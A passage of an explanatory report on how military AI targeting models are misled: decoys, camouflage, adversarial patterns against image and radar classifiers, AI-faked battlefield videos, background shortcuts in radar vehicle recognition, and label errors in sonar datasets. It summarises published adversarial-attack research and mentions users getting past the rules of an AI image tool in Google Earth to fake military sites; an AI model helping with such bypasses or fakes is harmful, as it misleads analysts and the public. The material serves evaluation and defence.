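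Newer results are less exact. The NGA, which has run Maven's imagery models since 2023, lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance among its achievements but gives no figures. It has set up an accreditation scheme with formal criteria for accuracy and reliability. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that two models have passed, one of them in Maven. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how current accuracy compares with the earlier 60 percent.

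Manson's reporting on the Pacific suggests that progress is uneven. The military began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese ships, and in 2025 it showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer only some of the time. Attempts to put such models on drones have largely failed, partly because each type of drone needs its own integration and the models arrive late. On an unmanned boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens may make the system lose track of a ship. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone maker said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

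Pierson, a former director of analysis at the NGA, nevertheless calls the technology mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. The disagreement is partly about which tasks the technology would perform. Pierson has in mind spotting changes at a known site and following ships or vehicles over time, with an analyst to interpret the results. Those tasks are easier than identifying the exact type of a half-hidden vehicle from a moving drone. Pierson accepts that identifying exact types needs constant retraining as enemies modify their equipment.

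Even a correct detection may not show whether the people detected are combatants. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts a survivor's statement that he and two friends, both killed, were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected the claim, but nobody disputes that the object was a vehicle. Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing a combatant from a non-combatant takes layers of data.

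### Camouflage and decoys

Camouflage removes the contrast that cameras depend on. Paint and netting break up a vehicle's outline in visible light. Against thermal cameras, an army can cover a hot surface with material that radiates poorly. The power a surface radiates is proportional to εT⁴, where T is its temperature above absolute zero and ε, its emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1. An engine deck at 47°C with an emissivity of 0.95 appears to be at about 43°C. Under a cover at the same temperature with an emissivity of 0.70, it appears to be at about 20°C, which on a mild day is close to the temperature of the ground. (This ignores heat reflected from the surroundings, which makes the real effect smaller.)

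Decoys mislead a model by adding false targets to an image. A good wooden gun has the right shape, so a model that reports a gun has done what its developers trained it to do, and a person looking at the same picture may agree. If an army has 20 real guns and 60 convincing replicas, a model that recognises every gun-shaped object will produce 80 detections, three-quarters of which will be replicas.

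In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones had spotted the replicas and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The claim came from Ukraine, which built the decoys, but Russia had by then reported destroying more HIMARS than the United States had delivered.

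China's military trains both to use decoys and to detect them. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at the Zhurihe range in which one side set out decoy guns and simulated troop signatures. The opposing force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at these false targets and revealed its own positions. Exercise control then announced that the opposing force had lost more than half of its firing units. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its training for crews to tell apart. Chinese companies sell inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage that works in visible light, infrared and radar at once.

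Exercise reports in the military press are a better guide to what the leadership wants units to practise than to how well those practices work. An umpire decides how many guns a side has lost, and stories about clever ruses are appealing to publish.

### Counting destroyed tanks in Kosovo

After the 1999 Kosovo war, investigators had a rare chance to check on the ground what airmen thought they had hit. NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days, mostly from above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire. People interpreted the same kinds of images that models use now.

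Yugoslav troops made fake guns from black logs on old truck wheels and a fake missile launcher from the metal-lined paper of milk cartons. They protected one bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river 300 yards upstream, and NATO aircraft attacked the false bridge repeatedly. These details come from *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), a Newsweek investigation by John Barry and Evan Thomas, who obtained the findings of a US Air Force team that had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter.

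| Count of Yugoslav losses | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | up to 450 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Air Force ground team, according to Newsweek | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The team found evidence on the ground for 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, defended the September figures, which also drew on cockpit video, pilots' reports, satellite images and witnesses. NATO argued that the Yugoslav army had towed many wrecks away before investigators arrived.

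That is plausible for some of them, so 14 tanks is better treated as a minimum. But removing almost 80 more would have been a large job for a retreating army, and the higher count relies on the same aerial evidence that the decoys were meant to corrupt. Cockpit video shows whether a bomb exploded where the pilot aimed much more reliably than it shows what was there. If a developer labelled such footage using the pilots' claims, a model trained on it could learn to classify a burning log as a destroyed gun.

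### Patterns designed to confuse a model

Some deceptions target only the model. An attacker can do something like training in reverse, keeping the model fixed and adjusting the colours of a pattern until the model's score for "car" drops. The result often looks like a meaningless blotch and would not fool a person. To work outdoors, the pattern must be effective across many angles, distances and kinds of light. It works best when the attacker has a copy of the model, which an enemy would usually lack.

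In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers made a classifier misread the sign in all of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8 percent of video frames filmed from a moving car. Most of the effect therefore persisted outside the laboratory, but the sign was large and at close range.

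A car or tank roof a few metres wide is about a dozen pixels across in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, so any detail in a pattern finer than a pixel blurs away. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patterns on and around real cars and photographed them from overhead. The patterns made a detector significantly less effective. The researchers say lighting, weather, season and distance are obstacles to repeating this against satellites.

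Adam Van Etten raised a different objection in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022). Van Etten designed 24 patterns to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans, and digitally added them to drone images. Many fooled the detector, but the patterns themselves were on average 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles they were supposed to hide. An army that painted its trucks this way might hide them from one model but reveal them to another trained to detect the patterns. However, the defender would first have to know that such patterns were in use, and real paint in real weather might be harder to detect than a digital overlay.

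Cruder methods may be more practical. In 2023 Russian crews began laying car tyres over the wings of their bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Centcom, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to identify an aircraft. No published test quantifies the effect, and the tyres may have been meant to confuse missiles that steer by comparing the target with a stored picture.

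*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a detection system on marines who walked around it. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, although a human sentry would have noticed the box. They correctly guessed that the model's training examples were people walking upright, and needed no access to the model itself.

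### False footage and false satellite images

An adversary can alter the scene itself with camouflage and decoys, or falsify the footage of it. Russia has done both to influence maps of the war in Ukraine. Researchers who map the front from open sources look for video of soldiers in a place they can identify from its buildings and roads. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have exploited this method by staging flag-raisings in villages they do not hold, using real video to give the false impression that Russia controls them.

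AI can fake footage of soldiers in a village without anyone sending them there. The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 35 videos that it suspected of AI alteration between 1 June and 30 August 2026, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Typically, someone films a real village from the air and uses a video generator to add soldiers with a flag. The standard check, matching the landscape to a map, then gives the correct location for an event that never happened. Some Russian bloggers supply a map to make this check easier.

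The inserted figures show the clearest signs of manipulation. In one video, a soldier was impossibly large for the surroundings and then vanished. In another, a flag melted into a roof. Commercial detection software flagged only ten of the 35 suspected videos with high confidence, and the institute says the tools miss some alterations that a trained observer can see. The videos also use cuts and sudden zooms to keep each figure on screen only briefly, which gives both software and people less to examine. Some of the 35 may be genuine, but the institute thinks the true number of manipulated videos is probably higher.

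Russian commanders do not always welcome these videos. After one showed the supposed capture of Bilyi Kolodiaz, in the Kharkiv region, a Russian source reported that a senior general had dismissed the commanders of the regiment and battalion involved.

A vision model would do little to expose these fakes, because "soldier with flag" correctly describes the picture. The fakes could also enter training datasets gathered from the internet, where a soldier shown as six metres tall would be an inaccurate example of a person.

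False satellite images existed before generative AI. In November 2014 Russian state television broadcast an image that supposedly showed a fighter jet attacking Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. The investigative group Bellingcat matched parts of it to older Google Earth imagery. Such fakes once took some skill, but the institute reports that users of an AI tool in Google Earth have apparently bypassed its rules and generated false images of military sites. It warns that Russian sources may adopt the technique but does not report that they have. An army with its own satellites has less to fear from such fakes than journalists and smaller states that rely on images others publish.

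### Second sensors, repeat passes and signed images

A second sensor can expose a decoy built to fool the first. A wooden launcher looks real in an optical image but has no warm engine, so a thermal camera may reveal it. Decoy makers respond by adding heaters, and metal reflectors that imitate a vehicle on radar. Each addition makes the decoy more expensive and harder to move, which helps the defender. Jatho and Kroll caution that it is still an open question whether more sensors make an AI system harder to deceive, because each one also gives an adversary another input to manipulate.

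Repeat passes over a target help when the model's errors are independent. If a model detects a certain tank in 60 percent of pictures, three independent looks have about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.4³) of detecting it at least once. But three looks at a tank under the same camouflage net in the same snow are not independent, and all three may miss it. Taking three looks also gives the model three chances to raise a false alarm.

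Comparing pictures over time catches decoys better because real units leave tracks, receive supplies and move. But a careful enemy can fake tracks by driving a lorry around the replicas, and can hide activity when a satellite is due, because orbits are predictable. Somebody must also make the comparison. At Minab, Albergotti reports, officials missed changes that comparing older and newer satellite pictures would have shown.

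Digital signatures can reveal changes made to an image or video file after it was signed. The camera or satellite computes a short code from the pixels and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. This would expose a flag inserted into a signed video. The method depends on keeping the key and the camera's software secure. In 2025 Nikon revoked the signing certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture that it had not taken.

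Most footage of the war in Ukraine has no digital signature, and messaging apps often strip signatures when people share a file. Analysts who rejected all unsigned video would lose most of their evidence, including genuine footage. A valid signature also does not protect against staged scenes. A picture of an inflatable tank can carry a valid signature, as can a video of two soldiers who raise a flag in a village and leave an hour later.

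## How can radar data mislead a model?

Radar sends out its own radio waves and measures the echoes, so it can fill the gaps that cameras leave at night and under cloud. Its images are harder to check than camera images because they record how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves, and an untrained person cannot tell one vehicle from another in them. If a model learns the wrong thing from radar images, few people will notice by looking at them.

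### How radar measures distance and speed

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If an echo returns after a time t, the object is at a distance of

R = ct/2,

where the division by two allows for the journey out and back. An echo that arrives after 100 microseconds comes from 15 kilometres away.

An approaching object also raises the frequency of the echo. If the radar transmits at frequency f and the object approaches at speed v, the rise is 2vf/c, where c is the speed of light. At 9.6 gigahertz, an aircraft approaching at 300 metres a second raises the frequency by 19,200 hertz. The same aircraft flying straight across the beam hardly changes the frequency, so the radar has to work out sideways motion by following the echo's position over time.

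Radar measurements do not identify an object, so an air-defence system has to infer what the object is from its speed, height and path, which an aircraft and a missile may share.

### How synthetic aperture radar builds an image

An ordinary radar beam widens with distance. At 9.6 gigahertz, the beam from an antenna 30 centimetres wide is about 100 metres across one kilometre away, so two lorries parked side by side produce a single echo. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) captures finer detail by sending pulses from many points along the path of an aircraft or satellite. For each patch of ground, a computer works out how its distance from the radar changed along that path, then lines up the echoes and adds them together, as if one very long antenna had received them. From an aircraft, the result can show details 10 to 30 centimetres across.

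The calculation assumes that everything on the ground is stationary, so it puts moving objects in the wrong place. Suppose an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second images a lorry 10 kilometres away that is moving towards it at one metre a second. The lorry appears about 100 metres from its true position (10,000 × 1/100), perhaps in a field beside the road.

SAR images also look grainy because each pixel covers many small surfaces, such as stones or stalks, whose echoes reinforce or cancel each other almost at random. This grain, known as speckle, makes a uniform field look like a scatter of bright and dark dots. Averaging four independent images halves the variation but requires more passes or reduces detail.

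The viewing angle changes a vehicle's appearance more than it would in a photograph. The depression angle is the angle at which the radar looks down from the horizontal. A vehicle blocks the radar waves and casts a shadow behind it, which is longest when the radar looks from low down. Its top is also closer to the radar than its base, so the top's echo returns early and the image shows it leaning towards the radar, an effect called layover. On flat ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length h/tan θ and leans by h × tan θ, where θ is the depression angle. For a vehicle 2.4 metres high this gives:

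| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.0 m | 0.6 m |
| 30° | 4.2 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.2 m |

Trees and buildings also cast shadows and cause layover. A building's shadow can hide a vehicle parked behind it, and a tree's echo can overlap a vehicle's echo.

### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

Most research on recognising vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images uses MSTAR, a collection that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in the 1990s. It shows ten military vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer, on flat grass. In the standard test, a model trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then identifies the same vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 percent right.

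*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger and harder collection from China's National University of Defense Technology. A drone imaged 40 types of civilian vehicle at four depression angles in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Fourteen labellers and two inspectors spent about four months marking the vehicles, using ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle stood. Even radar images therefore get their labels from human-reported data.

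### Recognising a vehicle that isn't there

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested how much of these scores depends on the vehicle. Shaya trained a common image-recognition network, ConvNeXt-Small, on three versions of each collection: the whole images, the images with a black square over the vehicle, and the images with everything outside that square blacked out. The square was the same size in every image of a collection, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. In MSTAR, the black square left only a 16-pixel-wide border of grass visible.

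| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Background removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A model could thus identify the missing vehicle from a strip of grass almost three times in four. The likely reason is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground while the radar imaged it from different sides, so the training and test images show the same patch. MSTAR's collection details are not public, so nobody can confirm this. ATRNet-STAR has a further weakness. Its standard test assigns images to training or testing at random, so two nearly identical views of one parked van can be split between the training and test sets.

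Most of the identifying information must have come from the ground, because accuracy with the vehicle removed fell to 6.9 percent when the scene was a new place. Part of a long shadow may have extended beyond the black square and revealed something about the vehicle, but the vehicle would cast a shadow in the new place too. Shaya also trained a network on only the square's position, and it scored just 5.2 percent on familiar scenes.

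These results show that the background contains a clue, but not that a network given the whole image relies on it, since the vehicle alone is enough for 98.5 percent accuracy on MSTAR. Better evidence comes from a network trained on the sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on the city, factory and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8 percent on fresh images from the training scenes and 22.8 percent on the new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8 percent, so the network had been using the background, which was misleading there.

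The background still explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy. Without the background outside the square, accuracy also fell, from 94.7 percent on the training scenes to 30.8 percent on the new ones. Some background remained inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle was only about 45. Buildings and trees also changed the echoes from the vehicles themselves, so a better way of ignoring the background would not fix this severe distribution shift.

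### Why pretraining on radar images did not help

ConvNeXt had first trained on ordinary photographs, so Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, which had been pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images from familiar scenes. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR against ConvNeXt's 73.3, and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR against 63.3. SARATR-X had become better at using the wrong clue, the area around the vehicle, and the usual test on whole images did not reveal this.

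The pretraining method may be responsible. SARATR-X learned by filling in hidden parts of radar images, and most of a typical image is terrain. Shaya suggests that this taught the model a lot about the texture of soil and vegetation, but has not tested the idea.

In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 percent, six points below ConvNeXt. That ranking is unreliable because Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with 19.5 percent for SARATR-X and 16.5 percent for ConvNeXt. Shaya also tried only one way of adapting SARATR-X and had to enlarge the images to fit it. Neither model came close to solving the problem of new scenes in either study.

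### Gaps in viewing angle

Shaya then trained networks on images from some depression angles and tested them on images from others, always with 230 images of each vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Networks got 83 to 89 percent right at the angle they had trained on.

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy. With a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained at one, two or three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. In a test at 45 degrees, training only on images taken at 30 degrees gave 71.0 percent, while a mixture of 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 percent because it contained fewer images taken at 30 degrees. Using more images in total might change this result.

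Steep views were the hardest. No network trained at other angles got more than 41.6 percent right at 60 degrees. Layover is a more likely explanation than shadows, because it changes most between 45 and 60 degrees, as the table above shows, while shadow length changes most between 15 and 30 degrees. Changes in which parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly may also contribute.

An army is likely to have radar images of its own vehicles from every angle but of an enemy's from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types only at 15. At 60 degrees, the network recognised the ten types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when the training data had no images of any type at that angle. It misidentified 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 better-covered types. Apparently it had learned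 to classify anything seen from steeply above as one of those 30.

With 69 percent accuracy on the 30 types at 60 degrees, the system would seem to work fairly well, so a user might trust it when it labelled an enemy launcher a friendly lorry. Shaya describes such errors as confident but reports no confidence scores, so a confidence threshold might still catch some of them. A simpler safeguard uses the radar's angle, which is always known. The software can calculate the gap between that angle and the angle of the nearest library image for each possible vehicle, and pass the picture to an analyst if the gap is large.

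### Earlier evidence and attempted corrections

Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting background terrain that the training and test images shared. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. MSTAR remained the standard anyway. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of studies in the field still rely on it.

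In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network trained on whole MSTAR images by blacking out parts of the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 27 percent when they hid the vehicle, 33 percent when they hid the clutter (the ground around the vehicle), and 65 percent when they hid the shadow. The network therefore relied on the clutter almost as much as on the vehicle, though the test may exaggerate this because the network had not been trained on images with blacked-out areas. The network also correctly identified the ZIL truck in 97 percent of its images when only the clutter was visible, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that "ZIL" may have been the network's default answer.

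Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on clutter. They replaced the vehicle, shadow and clutter with noise in every combination and averaged how much each region changed the score for the right answer. Clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the decision, depending on the network. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also had the highest clutter share, so anyone choosing among the eight by test accuracy would have picked the one that relied most on clutter.

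One clue they identified was the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which varied by vehicle type in the same way in the training and test data. They removed it by randomly rescaling the ground's brightness so that the ratio fell in the same narrow range for every type. The networks then relied less on clutter, but the larger ones still used its texture.

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a second network that learns to strengthen features of the vehicle and suppress those of the background. Adding it raised one model's accuracy on MSTAR from 92.8 to 98.6 percent. But the higher score is weak evidence that the model relies less on the background, since a model can also score higher on MSTAR by making better use of the grass around the vehicles.

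Results from new scenes are more informative. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of ten networks, HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, did best on new scenes. It scored 33.6 percent, twice ConvNeXt's score, but on familiar scenes it scored 89.1 percent to ConvNeXt's 96.0. Drawing outlines takes skilled labour, and many collections lack them. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) therefore proposes a network that learns to separate the vehicle from the clutter without outlines.

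Another approach is to break the link between vehicle and background during data collection, by parking every vehicle in turn on every patch of ground. Liu and colleagues moved their vehicles around the city and factory, but time and cost kept them from doing so often. Shaya proposes to test a cheaper substitute, which is to paste vehicles onto other backgrounds.

### Reflectors, jamming and false echoes

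An adversary can mislead radar by changing what reflects the waves or by transmitting signals. The simplest device is a corner reflector, three metal plates that meet at right angles like the corner of a box. It sends radio waves back towards their source from a wide range of directions, so a small one can look as bright as a much larger object. Vehicles also have corners like this, and Belloni and colleagues note that their echoes stay strong and stable as the angle changes, which makes them useful for recognition. A group of reflectors can imitate a vehicle's bright points, but imitating its shadow and its appearance from every side is harder.

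Jamming hides the radar echo in radio noise. The jammer has an advantage because its signal travels only one way, while the radar's signal must travel to the target and back. Doubling the distance from the radar reduces the jammer's noise to a quarter, but it reduces a target's echo to a sixteenth. Jamming usually leaves visible traces, such as bright streaks across a SAR image, so operators know that something is wrong. Software may still treat the jammed area as empty, as it may treat an area hidden by cloud in a photograph.

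False echoes are harder to notice. A transmitter records the radar's pulse and sends back a copy. If the copy is one microsecond late, the false object seems 150 metres further away, and a change in the copy's frequency makes the object seem to move. To put a sharp false vehicle into a SAR image, the copies have to change correctly from pulse to pulse as the radar aircraft flies past. A second radar in another place may reveal the false object, since it is unlikely to appear at the same spot from both.

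Researchers have also calculated small changes to radar images that make a model give the wrong answer. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, slightly warped MSTAR images, moving the background more than the vehicle to exploit the networks' reliance on clutter. Across eight networks, the warping turned an average of 78.6 percent of correct answers into wrong ones. Compressing the images first, a common defence, made little difference. Training one network on altered images helped more, cutting the attack's success rate from 82 to 63 percent.

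The researchers produced all these results by changing pixels in finished radar images, with full access to each network. They say that producing the same distortion physically "remains challenging" and suggest false echoes as a possible method. For now, an attacker would have to break into the system between the radar and the model, where they could delete the vehicle from the image instead of distorting it.

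### The Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado

Radar systems also misidentify objects even when no machine learning or adversary is involved. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The official inquiry's findings appear in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

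The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system had classified the object using criteria that people had written into its software, mainly about how an object flies. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry does not list a faulty radar measurement among the causes.

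A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have saved the aircraft. In IFF, a radar station sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply to the encrypted signal, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The software treated the lack of a reply as further evidence of a missile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would also fail to reply.

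The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and focused more on generic threats than on false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

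US Central Command put more weight on the failed IFF equipment, which its officials said had led the Patriot to misidentify the aircraft (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the shootdown, but it also listed the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training and airspace planning as contributory factors. The board's account is more convincing because equipment failures are predictable in a large air campaign and a safe system has to allow for them.

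The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Patriots probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error rate of one in a million could lead to a tragedy. When targets are rare, as in the search for fighters in a large population, false alarms become dangerous. The designers had made the system largely automatic to cope with heavy missile attacks, and against the nine missiles it had eight successes and one probable success. The board recommended giving operators more control.

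*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) argues that the 2003 Patriot failure was confined to one battery, whereas a flawed AI model would repeat its mistake wherever it ran. This overstates the difference, since other batteries with the same criteria in their software would have had the same weakness. A more important difference is that investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but testers have to work out what a neural network relies on by changing its inputs.

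### Tests that expose a background shortcut

Several control tests can do this for SAR models:

| Test | Procedure | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | Train and test with the vehicle blacked out | Accuracy well above guessing |
| Vehicle only | Train and test with the background blacked out | Higher accuracy on new scenes than with whole images |
| Position only | Show only where the blacked-out square lies | Accuracy well above guessing, because position gives the vehicle away |
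| Swapped background | Put test vehicles on different ground | A sharp fall in accuracy |
| New scene | Test in places absent from the training data | A sharp fall, from the background or other changes |

The background-only test reveals a flaw in the data but doesn't show whether a particular model relies on it. Testers can check a finished model by swapping the backgrounds and leaving the vehicles unchanged. Shaya cites work by Geng and colleagues in which swapping backgrounds reduced accuracy on MSTAR to between 50 and 60 percent. The edges left by pasting may cause some of the drop, so testers should also paste vehicles onto other patches of their original ground and compare the results.

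Shaya recommends publishing three things beside every accuracy figure: the background-only result, the vehicle-only result, and the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. The two results require only two extra training runs per test. An army that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but it can test it by swapping the backgrounds in images, or by parking its own vehicles somewhere the developer has never seen and flying a radar over them.

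## How are acoustic data and position broadcasts corrupted?

Seawater absorbs radar waves almost at once, so navies search under water with sound. On land, armies use microphones to detect lorries, guns and drones. Ships and aircraft also broadcast their positions. Researchers use the ships' broadcasts to label sound recordings of ships, so a false broadcast can lead to a false label.

### How sonar turns sound into a picture

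Passive sonar only listens, using underwater microphones called hydrophones. The sound of a ship's engines and propeller gives a clue to its type but no direct measure of its distance. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, as radar does, but the pulse also reveals the ship that sent it.

To identify a ship by its noise, software splits the recording into short windows and calculates the energy at each frequency in each window. These results, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, an image of frequency over time in which brighter areas are louder. A steady engine hum appears as a line parallel to the time axis, and propeller beats appear as regular stripes perpendicular to it.

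The length of a spectrogram's window limits the detail it can show. A window of T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T hertz apart. For one type of spectrogram, *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) used windows of 512 samples at 20,000 samples a second. Each window lasts 0.0256 seconds and separates frequencies about 39 hertz apart, so machine hums at 50 and 60 hertz would merge into one line. A one-second window would separate them but would blur together the beats of a propeller that beats eight times a second.

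Sea conditions also affect what a hydrophone records. Sound travels faster in warmer and deeper water, and it bends towards layers where it travels more slowly. A ship that a hydrophone picks up clearly in winter may therefore be faint at the same distance in summer. High frequencies fade soonest, so a distant ship sounds duller than a near one, and passing traffic can drown out both. Recordings also vary with the equipment. A recorder taking 20,000 samples a second captures nothing above 10,000 hertz, and each type of hydrophone has its own sensitivity. A model trained on one hydrophone in one channel may learn these features along with the sounds of the ships.

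### When a model has heard the ship before

Developers usually divide ship recordings between training and testing at random, so the same ship often appears in both. A model can then recognise an individual ship and recall its type, without learning what tankers or tugs have in common. Hashemi and Stout's team, whose work DARPA funded, measured the effect by keeping all recordings of a ship on one side of the division. They tested two popular public collections and a larger one of their own, with these results for one network:

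| Collection | Ships | Accuracy, ships shared | Accuracy, ships kept apart | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 265 | 71.0% | 58.8% | 25% |
| VTUAD | 93 | 88.8% | 41.6% | 20% |
| UniqueShip | 3,175 | 82.6% | 66.5% | 20% |

VTUAD's fall looks the worst, but that version of the collection contains only five tankers and nine passenger ships. Even with most of the ships in the training set, there are too few tankers for a model to learn how tankers in general sound. Some of the fall therefore reflects the shortage of ships as well as the loss of the shortcut.

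This shortcut relies on clues from the ship itself, whereas the networks trained on radar images recognised the ground around a vehicle. A model that recognises individual vessels would be useful to a navy that wants to follow one particular submarine, but it would be unreliable on a submarine that was not in its training data. A test on the same ships used in training would not reveal that weakness.

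Older published scores are hard to interpret for this reason. *Unraveling Complex Data Diversity in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2024) found that almost no earlier studies disclosed how they split their recordings. Its own split keeps pieces of one recording together, which is stricter than a random split, but a ship recorded twice may still appear in both the training and test sets.

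More recordings of the same ships improve accuracy only a little. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the hours of sound raised accuracy by about one percentage point, while doubling the number of ships raised it by about 2.5. If the gain from adding ships continued at that rate, raising accuracy from 66.5 percent to 80 percent would take more than five doublings, or over 100,000 ships. Navies have far fewer chances to record an adversary's vessels than their own.

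Missing position broadcasts can also corrupt the labels on acoustic data. The team's software labelled a recording "tanker" if a tanker was broadcasting from within two kilometres of the hydrophone and no other ship was broadcasting from within four. It labelled a recording "background" if no ship was broadcasting from within eight kilometres. The researchers then discarded background stretches longer than 22 hours because these turned out to contain many ships. They do not explain the mistake, but a gap in the broadcast record would cause it, since the software assumes no ships are nearby when there are no broadcasts. A warship with its transponder off would have the same effect, and a model could learn to classify the warship's noise as background.

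All three collections also come from the Strait of Georgia, off western Canada, so even the 66.5 percent figure measures performance only on new ships in the same waters.

### Sonar images of the seabed

Mine hunters use side-scan sonar, which sends pulses out to each side of a moving boat or towed device and builds an image of the seabed from the echoes. Rocks and ripples in the sand can look like mines. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026) describes a test on 1,299 such images, collected by the Finnish Navy in the cluttered waters of the Baltic, with four categories: mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks. The best result, 73.29 percent, came from combining several models and merging mines with mine-like objects, as naval procedure does.

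The dissertation's summary attributes the models' failure to poor-quality sensor data, but its fuller account of the study cites both difficult images and a small dataset. The test could not separate these two causes, because that would require clear and poor images of the same objects. Overall accuracy also doesn't show the share of mines that the model missed, which a ship's captain would most want to know.

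### Acoustic decoys

In 1943 Allied ships began to tow noisy metal pipes, called Foxers, to lure away German torpedoes that homed in on the sound of propellers. The pipes were louder than the ship, but they also interfered with its own sonar. Later decoys imitate a vessel's noise more closely or respond to an active sonar pulse with a false echo. A model that classifies spectrograms may be unable to reject a good imitation, because its sound matches the vessel's. Echoes can help distinguish the two, since a small decoy returns an echo from a single point, while a long hull returns echoes from several.

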